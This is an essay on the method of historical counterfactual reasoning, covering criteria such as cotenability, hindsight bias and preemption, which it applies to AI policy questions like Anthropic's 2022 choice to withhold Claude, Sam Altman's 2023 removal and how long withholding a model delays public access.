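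Some miracle worlds seem more reasonable, such as one without nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would have stayed at peace in such a world, because both were fairly satisfied with the status quo and remembered the Second World War. Lebow classes it as a miracle world because removing the weapons would mean rewriting a century of science and politics. A plausible world could only change the date they arrived. The same probably applies to large language models, which a historian could plausibly delay by a year but could not remove from the 2020s.

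Miracle worlds are useful for testing theories. If Mueller is right that memories of the last war would have kept the peace, then nuclear deterrence was redundant, which is worth knowing even though nobody could have undone the invention of nuclear weapons. Lebow compares this to epidemiologists giving HIV an arbitrary infection rate in a model to see which combination of measures would best contain it.

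A historian who has allowed one miracle still has to make the rest of the story consistent with it. Mueller left the other events of the Cold War unchanged, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But without nuclear warheads, Khrushchev would have had little reason to send missiles to Cuba, because conventional missiles could not have deterred an American invasion and might have provoked one.

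### Whether the steps hold together

Philosophers and political scientists call the next requirement cotenability. The antecedent must not undercut the other conditions that lead to the consequent.

The best-known failure comes from Robert Fogel's study of American growth without railways. Besides his calculations about canals and wagons, Fogel argued that Americans without railways would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars would almost certainly have built railways too. The objection is a good one, but it damages only the part of the argument that depends on the engine, since farmers could have sent wheat by canal without any new invention.

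Richard Nixon's narrow loss to John F. Kennedy in the 1960 presidential election provides another example. Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, which would have made him likely to bomb the missile sites in Cuba in 1962 but would also have made the missile crisis itself unlikely. As president, he would not have had Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to argue for restraint. But Lebow points out that a more hawkish president would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba for Khrushchev to arm.

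Lebow adds a related criterion about the changes needed to bring about the antecedent. For Nixon to become president, he would have had to win the election, and whatever made him win might also have changed American or Soviet policy.

Ferguson broke several of these rules in *The Pity of War*, where he argued that Germany might have averted the First World War by building a larger army in 1913. Lebow replies that France and Russia would have responded. If each had expanded its army by only half as much as Germany, the German generals would have been no better off. Ferguson also concedes that the extra spending was "politically impossible", so both the antecedent and the steps from it to peace are implausible. The claim that a company could have made AI safer by getting further ahead of its rivals has a similar problem, because the rivals might have sped up.

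Fearon would avoid such problems by keeping the antecedent and the consequent close together in time and, in some sense, in space. He would consider only antecedents that seem likely to produce the intended consequent and little else. The political scientist Steven Weber objects that this rewards people for varying the causes they already understand. To know that a change would affect only one thing, a researcher would need a nearly complete understanding of the situation, and "if we knew this, we would no longer need counterfactuals." Of Fearon's requirements, Levy keeps only closeness in time. Ferguson remarks that even this would disqualify most of Lebow's own book about a world in which Franz Ferdinand lives.

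Weber's objection is sound if every counterfactual must pass Fearon's test, but the test is still useful as a warning against overconfidence. Fearon also suggests a more modest aim: researchers who can't show what would have happened without a cause may still be able to show that the actual outcome would not have happened. For example, they might show that an AI company would not have released a model in June with the same safeguards if there had been no intervention, even if they can't show when it would have released the model.

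The remaining tests concern what happens after the alternative past departs from the real one. Lebow and Levy both check for later events that would push history back towards its real course. Lebow also considers how quickly a chain of steps becomes improbable as it gets longer, and Levy compares more than one alternative.

### How much theory a historian needs

Levy, like Tetlock and Belkin, wants an alternative past to be consistent with well-established theoretical generalizations. Ferguson would drop this rule because he knows of no such generalizations in history. Hawthorn, who distrusted theory as a guide, would have agreed.

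Levy and Ferguson differ less than they seem to. As Elman and colleagues note, Levy admits that international relations has few established laws. He thinks that "contingent generalizations" can often replace laws in a single case. These are patterns that hold under specific conditions and need not hold elsewhere. One example is Cottier's trend in training compute, which describes one industry over some years.

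Lebow also objects to deriving alternatives from theory because the accidents that make the best antecedents lie outside any theory of politics. Theories about the structure of states or of the international system need antecedents so large that they are miracles, such as a democratic Russia after 1918. Theory can also make prejudice look respectable. During the Cold War many American scholars and officials believed that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion, and they readily accepted counterfactuals that fitted this belief. Better evidence might not have helped, because nobody had stated the theory in a form that evidence could refute. Lebow therefore asks only that researchers name the theories and assumptions they rely on, so that readers can judge them.

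That seems the best version of the rule. Some version is necessary because a historian who drops the rule about theory still uses theory but stops checking it. Ferguson's own argument about the German army, for example, assumes that a stronger state behaves with more restraint, and Lebow complains that Ferguson gives no grounds for this generalization.

The philosopher Veli Virmajoki (2024) argues in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* that inferring a consequent from an antecedent always requires generalizations, and that historians of real events need them too. How far these generalizations can be trusted depends on the case. It takes very little theory to say that a scientific article would not have been written without the earlier article it comments on. Saying that a younger scientific community would have accepted a new idea sooner requires the principle that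 old scientists rarely change their minds, evidence that it applied to this community, and data on the members' ages. Saying how physics would have developed without Einstein also requires a philosophical view about why scientists accept theories.

Economists have more theory than most historians, but Morgan finds that they have no simple rules for accepting or rejecting an alternative world either. They use what they know of the facts and the theory to judge whether it is plausible or well reasoned. A well-reasoned world can still be implausible. The mathematics in McAfee's paper about Columbus falling off the edge of the earth might be flawless, but we would learn nothing about 1492 from it. Lebow thinks his eight criteria can weed out poor counterfactuals but can't prove that one is good.

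### Changing the past by stipulation

Virmajoki thinks these lists put too much weight on whether the antecedent was plausible. He relies on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causes.

In the standard example, air pressure drops, a barometer's reading falls, and a storm follows. Pushing the needle down with a finger also lowers the reading, but it doesn't bring a storm. The finger is the right change to imagine when testing whether barometers cause storms, because it changes the reading without changing anything else that affects the weather. Woodward calls such a change an intervention. It is still the right change to imagine in an abandoned house, where a drop in air pressure is much more likely than a finger on the needle.

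Virmajoki treats history in the same way. During the 1919 solar eclipse, the astronomer Arthur Eddington observed that the sun's gravity bends starlight by the amount Einstein had predicted. To find out how much this observation mattered, we can imagine that clouds had hidden the eclipse and follow events from there. We don't need to show that clouds were likely. If we look for the most plausible way for Eddington to have failed, we may end up studying the effects of whatever made him fail rather than the effects of the missing observation.

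Suppose that a shortage of money was the most likely reason for the board of Alder, the invented AI company, to reject the testing rule. The same shortage might also lead Alder to dismiss safety staff and release the model sooner. If the model then went on sale early, the shortage would be partly responsible, and an assessor who attributed the whole difference to the missing rule would overstate the rule's effect. It would be better to suppose that one director voted the other way while the company's finances stayed the same.

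Virmajoki also points out that what people once thought plausible is a poor guide to what was possible. Few physicists at the end of the nineteenth century expected the revolution that followed in their subject.

Virmajoki is right about how to measure an effect, but Hawthorn wanted to know what people could have done, and we can't learn that by stipulating a change. Someone who says that Alder's rule delayed a model needs only a clean intervention, but to say that Alder could have done without the rule, they have to show that the board might have voted it down. A good minimal rewrite, such as changing one director's vote, is often enough to support both claims.

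### What hindsight does to judgement

The people who apply these tests know what actually happened, and this affects their sense of what else could have happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, reprinted from 1975) tested this effect on about 370 students in Israel. Each student read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. The other four groups were each also told that a different outcome had occurred, so three groups received a false ending.

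Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory also rose, from 21% to 38%, among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons across four events, and in every one students rated the outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won thought it very relevant that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it much less relevant.

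In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and told them to answer as if they did not know it. They still overestimated how much they would have foreseen, which suggests that trying to ignore an ending is not enough to correct for hindsight.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a record of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's 1975 paper. The successful attempt repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. Psychologists have since found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the effect is probably real. But Fischhoff's percentages are a poor guide to its size among experts who have studied a case for years.

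Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy specialists when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent ending had become impossible. These are logically the same moment, but Lebow reports that the experts saw substantially more contingency when asked about violent endings. In effect, they thought peace was already certain at a time when they also thought war was still possible.

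In another experiment, Tetlock and Lebow divided experts into three groups and asked how inevitable the crisis had been. The first group received only the question. The second also received three moments when events might have gone differently. The third received the same three moments, with an argument for why each alternative was plausible. The more material the experts received, the more contingent they judged the crisis to be.

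In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017, first published in 2001), Tetlock and Lebow report that experts were more likely to reject claims that history nearly went differently if they were strongly committed to a general law of politics and preferred settled explanations.

Lebow welcomes the effect of the extra material as a way to correct hindsight bias, though he acknowledges that it uses one bias against another. People overestimate the likelihood of events that someone has described to them vividly. In an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants who read stories about what might happen to patients after therapy judged those outcomes more likely than other participants did, even when they knew the stories were hypothetical. Tetlock and Lebow's third group may have seen more contingency simply because someone had argued for it.

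The experiments cannot show which answer was right. The experts who dated the certainty of peace earlier than the impossibility of war made a mistake, but either answer could be the wrong one. Fischhoff accepts that nobody can establish the correct probability of a unique event. Nolan adds that calling hindsight a bias means taking a side, because someone who thinks most events were inevitable would see nothing to correct.

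So the extra detail probably corrects a bias in people who had never considered an alternative and adds one in people who have heard only about alternatives. An assessor can reduce this second bias by describing the routes to the actual outcome as fully as the routes away from it, and by checking that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 100%. A study that lists five ways a company might have delayed a model, and no reasons why it would have gone ahead anyway, will make the release date look easier to change than it was.

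### Historians who object

E. H. Carr called counterfactuals a parlour game. He thought that nobody could check them and that accidents like the shape of Cleopatra's nose could not explain anything important. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock contrasts Carr with Fogel, who, like Hawthorn, saw that causal claims imply alternatives. Carr made such claims himself. Lebow notes that Carr described Stalin as having hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him.

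Richard Evans, a historian of Germany, makes a more detailed case in *Altered Pasts*. He argues that counterfactual histories are mostly wishful thinking by conservatives, and that they derive large effects from small accidents by leaving out the context. He also says that historians prefer to add causes until an event is overdetermined, meaning that it would still have happened without one of them.

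In the forum with Elman and colleagues, Ferguson replies that many decision makers really did choose between alternatives, and that Evans knows this when he writes history. Evans wrote in his book on the rise of the Nazis that their triumph was "far from a foregone conclusion" until early 1933.

Evans has a point about wishful thinking, and Ferguson is an example. He suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, Europe might have become something like today's European Union. Lebow finds no chain of reasoning from a German victory to that happy result. But this is a reason to test counterfactuals more strictly rather than abandoning them. Evans's own remark about overdetermination relies on one, because saying that an event would have happened even without one of its causes is a claim about an alternative past. People who think a safety policy made no difference because competition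 would have produced the same safeguards are also making such a claim, and they too need evidence for it.

Nolan concedes that long and elaborate alternative histories are marginal to good historical work, and defends shorter and more feasible ones.

The philosopher Alexander Maar is more cautious in *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (2014). He accepts that counterfactuals can give historians ideas, but thinks historians could get the same ideas in other ways. He also rejects the claim that counterfactuals show history to be chaotic. He does defend using them to weigh causes. Diane Kunz, for example, argued that Kennedy would have fought in Vietnam much as Lyndon Johnson did, which makes Johnson less important in explaining the war. Mark Almond argued that the Soviet Union would have lasted longer under a more cynical leader than Gorbachev, which makes Gorbachev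 more important in explaining its collapse.

Maar explains the contrast with a definition from the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem. An outcome is contingent to the extent that small changes in earlier conditions would have altered it, and necessary to the extent that many different conditions would have led to the same kind of result. On this definition, an event can have ordinary causes and still be highly contingent. Maar's defence is narrow, but it covers the needs of an assessor of AI policy, who has to find out how much one measure mattered among many causes.

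### One delay and a general halt

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had added protections to Claude Opus 4. Supporters of AI safety might be interested in an alternative past in which Anthropic instead held the model back for three months, or in one in which every frontier developer stopped training new models for the same three months.

The delay and the halt can both pass the test of clarity, although the halt takes more work to define. The delay concerns one company and one model, but for the halt someone has to decide which companies count as frontier developers and whether small experiments count as training.

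The delay requires a much smaller rewrite of the past than the halt does. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, so we need only suppose that a late test found a fault in the new protections and that the managers decided to wait. We would need evidence to judge whether they would have waited, but nothing about the company has to change first. The halt would have required at least the eight rival developers in the United States and China that Bommasani and colleagues listed that March to stop at the same moment. They had no agreement to do so and no way to check on each other.

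The halt does even worse on Lebow's test of what would bring the antecedent about. A terrible accident in April 2025 might have stopped everyone, but it would also have changed laws, research and customers' behaviour whether or not anyone stopped training, so we could not attribute the later course of AI to the halt. If we instead follow Virmajoki and stipulate the halt without the accident, eight competitors stop for no reason, and we have no idea what such companies would do after the three months.

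Cotenability is another difficulty for the halt if the claimed consequent is that safety researchers would have used the pause to catch up. Some of their techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by training models, so a strict enough halt would have stopped part of their work too.

The effects of a halt are easier to trace in one respect, because if every frontier developer stops, no frontier rival is left to release a similar model in the meantime. If only Anthropic waits, another developer might release one within weeks, and the delay would barely change what customers could buy. The delay is therefore a plausible world, though its consequences are uncertain, while the halt is a miracle world, at least for May 2025. The halt could still help to test a theory, such as the idea that progress would quickly return to its old trend after an interruption. If the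 main developers later signed an agreement to stop under certain conditions, with inspectors to verify it, a historian could plausibly begin an alternative past with a halt from then on.

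## Showing that decision makers could have chosen otherwise

Anyone who says that Anthropic could have held Claude Opus 4 back for three months needs to know who at the company could have ordered the delay, and whether they considered it. The first step in an assessment is therefore to identify the decision, when it was made, who made it and what options they had.

The alternative has to be just as specific. "If Anthropic had released its first model" could mean that the company opened a free chatbot to the public, sold access to a few businesses, or let some researchers try it.

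It also matters who favored the option. Evidence that an engineer wanted to release a model doesn't show that the company might have released it, unless the engineer had some chance of persuading the people in charge.

### Written records, interviews and neglected options

Ferguson accepts only alternatives that people considered and recorded at the time, in records that have survived and that historians accept as valid sources. Levy objected in a footnote that people don't write everything down and that some records disappear. Ferguson answered in the forum with Elman and colleagues that historians have practically no other way to learn what people contemplated.

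Levy had already suggested interviewing people who were there. Elman notes that Levy and Ferguson may be closer than they realise, because Ferguson's rule allows "some other form of record" besides paper. A tape of a meeting would clearly qualify, but a taped interview four years later is more doubtful, since it records what someone remembers about the meeting or would like others to believe.

They disagree more seriously about options that nobody considered. Levy follows the historian Paul Schroeder, who wanted historians to examine the possibilities that leaders failed to see as well as those they weighed. Levy adds that the historian must explain why the leaders missed the option. If they missed it because a message got lost in an office that normally passes messages on, the historian can restore the option with a small change to the past. If they ignored it because they lacked the resources,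 or expected its drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, the historian would have to change their situation too, so the rewrite would no longer be minimal.

Lebow complains that Ferguson's rule would limit historians to deliberate decisions by people who felt secure enough to write down their thoughts. It excludes impulses, oversights and accidents. Ferguson doesn't keep to the rule himself. He imagines a larger German army in 1913, which the chancellor never seriously considered. He also suggests that General Ludendorff should have asked for an armistice in April 1918, which, according to Lebow, does not seem to have occurred to Ludendorff.

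Ferguson's rule would reward AI companies for secrecy. If a company's lawyers tell managers to discuss risky releases only by phone, the managers leave no record of alternatives, and a later historian has to treat their decisions as the only ones they could have made. A company that has to disclose its emails in a lawsuit will seem to have had many more choices, even if its managers were no freer to choose.

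Levy's rule would admit the phone call if someone who was on it described it. But it also lets an executive who never thought of delaying a model claim years later that the company agonised over a delay. And it still excludes some options that a company's critics might want to consider. A small developer may never have discussed a two-year pause because it would have run out of money during it, so an alternative past with the pause needs a richer company.

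It is probably best to accept all three kinds of option but hold each to a different standard of evidence. A message from the time that sets out an option can support a firm claim that decision makers could have chosen it. If the only evidence is an interview, the claim should stay provisional until someone finds a document or an independent witness. If nobody considered the option, the claim needs evidence about why decision makers missed it.

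Levy also points out that the closer leaders came to choosing differently, the less history the counterfactual has to rewrite. He cites two political scientists, Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, who would admit only options that decision makers considered and narrowly rejected. That requirement is too strict, but a company's record of a close vote is excellent evidence that its leaders could have chosen otherwise.

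### Ranking the evidence about AI developers

The litigation between Elon Musk and OpenAI has given outsiders an unusual amount of material about one developer. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, along with its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The exhibits include corporate documents and emails from as early as 2015. The Verge's running list, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, includes many of them.

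The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from most to least trustworthy. The ranking reflects how close each kind is to the decision and what motive its author may have had to mislead.

| Evidence | Closeness to the decision | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Dated internal messages | Staff write them while the options are still open | The writer may be trying to win an argument with colleagues |
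| Board records | Directors approve them at the time or soon afterwards | Minutes are formal and often leave out disagreements |
| Court exhibits | As close as the original document | Each side shows the documents that help its case |
| Sworn testimony | Usually years later | Witnesses may have money or a reputation to protect, though they risk prosecution if they lie |
| Interviews | Months or years later | Nobody cross-examines the speaker |
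| Later public statements | Often years later | The speaker chooses the subject, the audience and the moment |

The order is only a starting point. If an exhibit is an internal message that the court has made public, its date matters more than its exhibit number. People writing emails in 2015 weren't trying to win a lawsuit that began in 2024. But lawyers chose which emails the jury saw, so a reader should look for the rest of the conversation.

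The testimony needs more caution because both sides had so much to gain. Musk wanted as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while OpenAI argued that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and even to pass that control to his children. To judge whether the founders could have kept OpenAI a nonprofit, it is better to start with the messages they exchanged while discussing it and use the testimony mainly to interpret them.

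Even the best documents are better evidence of options than of motives. For a book on Cold War crises, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials from both sides, but they still had no hard evidence of why Kennedy and Khrushchev made some of their most important decisions. Khrushchev told different officials what each of them wanted to hear, and Lebow suspects that Khrushchev himself was never clear about which of his goals in Cuba mattered most. A company's chief executive may be no clearer about why the company didn't release a model.

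### Anthropic's decision about Claude in 2022

Anthropic reportedly had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and chose not to release it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, dates the decision to the summer of 2022, some three months before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic was about a year old, had roughly 50 employees, and had just finished training Claude, which was far more powerful than anything the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen before. Amodei knew that a release could bring the company fame and fortune, but he worried about the consequences and chose to keep testing the model internally.

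The public evidence about this decision is the kind listed at the bottom of the table. No court has published Anthropic's messages from that summer, so outsiders depend on later statements by the company and its chief executive.

Even the date of Claude's training is uncertain. Anthropic wrote in a March 2023 statement of its views on safety that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022. This account and Perrigo's may refer to different stages of the same work. But if the model was ready in the spring, Anthropic held it back for at least six months before ChatGPT appeared, about twice as long as Perrigo's account implies.

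The stated reasons have also varied. In the March 2023 statement, Anthropic said it had prioritized using Claude for safety research and had since begun releasing the model because the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Perrigo's profile mentions worry about the consequences and a wish for more safety testing. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported.

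These reasons are compatible, but they imply different things about what Anthropic might otherwise have done. If it mainly wanted to finish testing, good results in September might have led to a release in October. If it feared a race, good results would not have been enough, because even a perfectly safe chatbot could have started one. The 2023 remark about the narrowing gap fits the fear of a race fairly well, since a company that fears showing rivals what is possible has less to fear once another company has shown them.

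By March 2023, however, ChatGPT had clearly set off a frenzy. Amodei may have foreseen it in the summer of 2022, or he may remember a vague unease as something more definite, as Fischhoff's work on hindsight would lead us to expect. Maar discusses a similar problem with the Treaty of Waitangi, which Britain signed with Maori chiefs in New Zealand in 1840. Fear of a French or American takeover can explain the treaty only if the British government knew of such plans and feared them at the time, so evidence that the French were interested isn't enough. Likewise, the race that followed ChatGPT is not evidence that Anthropic's managers feared one beforehand.

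Safety may not have been the only reason. Amodei has told Fortune that when Anthropic started, its founders had no idea how or when it would make money. A company without a business plan has less reason to hurry a product out. To turn a trained model into a product, Anthropic's 50 people would also have had to run the servers, block abuse and answer complaints while continuing their research. Anthropic had announced $580 million in new funding that April, so it could probably have paid for a modest launch, but its managers might reasonably have preferred to use the money and staff for the next model.

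Amodei has called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Knowingly giving up a lot of money is good evidence that a company had a strong reason. But the size of the loss became clear only after ChatGPT succeeded. To judge Amodei's motives, we need to know how much he expected to lose in the summer of 2022, and a sales forecast from that time would be better evidence than his 2026 estimate. Anthropic also sells itself as the careful AI company, so he has a commercial motive to tell the story this way, though that doesn't make it false.

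It is easier to judge whether Anthropic could have released Claude. *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) reports that Amodei has compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. If the comparison is accurate, releasing Claude was in Anthropic's self-interest, and holding it back was the surprising choice. Levy considers an alternative past especially plausible when it was more likely beforehand than what actually happened. By Amodei's description, then, a world in which Anthropic released Claude requires only a very small rewrite of history.

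The comparison was also made later, and the gains from release were less certain in 2022 than the fixed prison sentences in the game. Still, the company had a working model, enough money for a small launch and, by Perrigo's account, a chief executive who found the decision difficult. It could probably have chosen a limited release that summer or autumn. Whether it could have offered a free chatbot to millions of people is less certain, because that would have required far more computing power and staff.

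Levy would accept the limited release as a plausible alternative based on the interviews. Ferguson would require a record from 2022, such as a launch plan or a message in which someone argued for release and lost. Such a message could also show which objection won the argument. Until one appears, the evidence that Anthropic could have released Claude is much stronger than the evidence that safety concerns stopped it.

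### The removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts that he returned five days later after employees protested. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member who helped organise the dismissal, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He had written a 52-page document about Altman's conduct, according to Republic World. He then came to fear the company would collapse, expressed regret and voted to bring Altman back.

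The directors removed Altman, which shows that they could. It is harder to show that they could have made the removal last. That alternative begins during the five days, when hundreds of employees were threatening to resign and the directors may have been quickly running out of options. They could have refused to reinstate him, but they might then have controlled a company with few employees left.

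They might also have avoided the revolt by explaining themselves better at the start. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour. Levy's rule about neglected options is useful here. If the directors failed to prepare an explanation because they were in a hurry, a historian needs to change little to imagine them giving one. If they kept quiet on legal advice, or to protect colleagues who had complained in confidence, the historian would first have to remove that lasting reason for silence.

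A lasting removal of Altman is also a good test of Hawthorn's rule that historians may vary people's choices but not the people who choose. The rule allows the antecedent, because the directors keep their characters and only decide differently. From then on, however, someone else makes every decision that Altman would have made. Removing Altman, like removing Lincoln, can show how much depended on him but not which options he had. Maier objected that Hawthorn's rules exclude questions about how much one person mattered. This case supports his objection, because Altman was in fact briefly removed as chief executive, so it would be strange to rule out a world without him in that role.

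Levy would side with Maier. He regards a change of leader as one of the best minimal rewrites, because it can leave institutions and public attitudes as they were. He cites Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who found that assassination attempts that killed a leader affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, while failed attempts did not. But he warns that a new leader brings other changes, such as different advisers.

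At OpenAI, the other changes might have been larger than the change of leader. If most of the staff had followed Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, the alternative past would mainly show what happens when an AI company loses its employees. To isolate Altman's influence, an assessor has to suppose that most of the staff stayed and explain why they would have.

The assessor also has to name a successor. Lebow argues that to judge Mikhail Gorbachev's importance to the end of the Cold War, historians have to study the other men who might have led the Soviet Union in 1985 and infer their policies from their records. OpenAI had two interim chief executives during the five days, first Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, and then Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. They might have run the company quite differently from each other, so "OpenAI without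 Altman" is too vague to support a prediction about safety.

Accounts differ on whether the dismissal was a safety intervention. Shear said when he took over that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. At the trial, Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

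All these witnesses had something at stake. OpenAI's new board commissioned the review and published the summary after Altman had returned as chief executive. Toner has a controversial decision to defend. Because Sutskever had a financial stake in OpenAI, Musk's lawyers tried unsuccessfully to have the court treat him as a hostile witness. His criticism of Altman went against that financial interest, which makes it more credible, but he had also founded a competing laboratory by then.

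The accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. The directors could have had no disagreement with Altman about any particular model and still believed they couldn't oversee a dangerous technology through a chief executive they didn't trust. In that case, distrust was the immediate reason for the dismissal, and safety was part of why the distrust mattered, at least to some of them. That would be enough to make the dismissal a safety intervention, even with mixed motives. Sutskever's 52 pages and the directors' messages from before November 17 are better evidence of what they believed than anything said in Oakland.

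## Whether other developers would have produced the same outcome

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's decision could therefore have kept capable chatbots from the public only until then. To judge what one company's restraint achieved, an assessor has to find out what the other companies were about to do.

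### Two fires and one house

Suppose two fires are approaching a house. Fire A gets there first and burns it down, but fire B would have done the same an hour later. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, take the example from a 1988 article by Wright and remark that many juries would call fire A the cause. But by the ordinary counterfactual test, fire A didn't cause the damage, because the house would have burned without it. Fire B can't have caused it either, because it never reached the house, so the test identifies no cause.

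Philosophers call this preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines it as a case in which two routes might each have been enough to produce the outcome, but only one operated and the other could not. If both fires had reached the house at the same moment, its destruction would have been overdetermined, because each fire was enough and neither arrived first. In debates about AI, people also call an outcome overdetermined when they mean only that it would have happened anyway, which is true in both versions of the story.

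Halpern and Pearl repair the test by asking whether the outcome depends on fire A in slightly different circumstances. Suppose firefighters would have reached the house after fire A but before fire B. Then the house would have survived without fire A, so fire A counts as a cause. They can't allow every change, because if nobody had started fire A, the outcome would depend on fire B, and fire B would count as a cause too. They therefore exclude, roughly, changes that interfere with the process that actually burned the house.

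The firefighters are the most useful part of the story for judging AI policy. A company that withholds a dangerous model is like firefighters who put out fire A while fire B is still approaching. If a rival will soon release a similar model, withholding only delays the arrival of such a model, and the value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses it to prepare defenses. A company that releases a harmful model may deserve blame even if a rival would have released the same thing a week later, but a rule that stopped the first company would have delayed the release by only a week.

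Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, proposes that we may treat a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that another cause produced the outcome first. Suppose a company with a safety policy and nervous business customers adds a filter to its model, and either the policy or the customers could have been enough to prompt this. If the company's spokesman credits the policy alone, he needs something like a dated message showing that engineers built the filter to comply with the policy before any customer asked for it.

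In *Counterfactual Thinking as a Scientific Method*, the historian Wenzlhuemer (2009) argues that researchers can't untangle cases like the two fires mentally and have to write the alternatives down.

### The Iraq War under President Gore

The political scientist Frank Harvey has a good way of setting out alternative worlds. Many people believe that George W. Bush and the neoconservatives in his administration caused the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They compare the actual world with one in which Al Gore won the 2000 election and there was peace. Harvey adds a third world, in which Gore won and the United States invaded anyway, and he finds it more plausible than the peaceful one. As Elman and colleagues explain, he thinks researchers pay too little attention to worlds in which the supposed cause is missing but the outcome still happens.

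It is hard to state the usual explanation carefully without considering the third world. *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, a discussion of Harvey's book, quotes his reasoning that if the neoconservatives were necessary for the war, then a Gore presidency would have been sufficient for peace. Anyone who blames the neoconservatives is therefore making a claim about Gore and needs evidence about him.

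In *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, Harvey (2012) defends his claim about Gore against Lebow, who had reviewed the book. The Clinton administration, with Gore as vice president, had bombed Iraq in 1998. Harvey argues that after September 11 Gore would have wanted weapons inspectors back in the country, and that the only way to get them there with a strong mandate was the strategy Bush followed through the United Nations. Lebow objected that the public worried about Iraq largely because Bush's officials kept telling it to, and that politicians often don't do what they say they would. Harvey answers that he never relied on statements alone, and that almost no statements by Gore or his advisers pointed towards peace.

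Harvey makes a good case that Gore would have pushed for inspections. His case that inspections would then have led to an invasion is weaker, since a different president might have accepted an inconclusive result without invading. But the three-way comparison is useful even if he is wrong about Gore.

Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The obvious alternative is a world in which it has neither the policy nor the protections. A third possibility is a world in which it has no such policy but adds much the same protections because its lawyers or largest customers insist on them. An assessor who never looks for evidence of this third possibility will give the policy all the credit for the protections.

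### How long a release was delayed

When a company holds back a model, an assessor can put the comparison into numbers. The delay in first public access is the earliest date on which any developer actually released such a model, minus the earliest date on which any developer would have released one in the alternative world:

delay = min(a₁, a₂, …) − min(b₁, b₂, …)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the developers' actual release dates, and b₁, b₂ and so on are their dates in the alternative world.

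Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in month 0 but waits until month 9 to release it, and a rival releases an equally capable model in month 6. Without the wait, the public would have had access to a model this capable in month 0. The laboratory therefore delayed public access by only six months, although it waited nine.

If the rival was going to release its model in month 1 whatever the laboratory did, the delay is only one month.

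The laboratory might also speed up the rival's release. Suppose it announces the model in month 0 but refuses to release it, and the rival, having learned that such a model is possible, releases its own in month 6 instead of month 12. The public gets access six months later than if the laboratory had released its model immediately, but three months earlier than if the laboratory had kept quiet and released it in month 9.

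| Rival's actual release | Alternative world | First actual access | First access in the alternative | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Laboratory releases at once | Month 6 | Month 0 | 6 months |
| Month 1, whatever the laboratory does | Laboratory releases at once | Month 1 | Month 0 | 1 month |
| Month 6, hurried by the announcement | Laboratory releases at once | Month 6 | Month 0 | 6 months |
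| Month 6, hurried by the announcement | Laboratory waits in silence until month 9 | Month 6 | Month 9 | −3 months |

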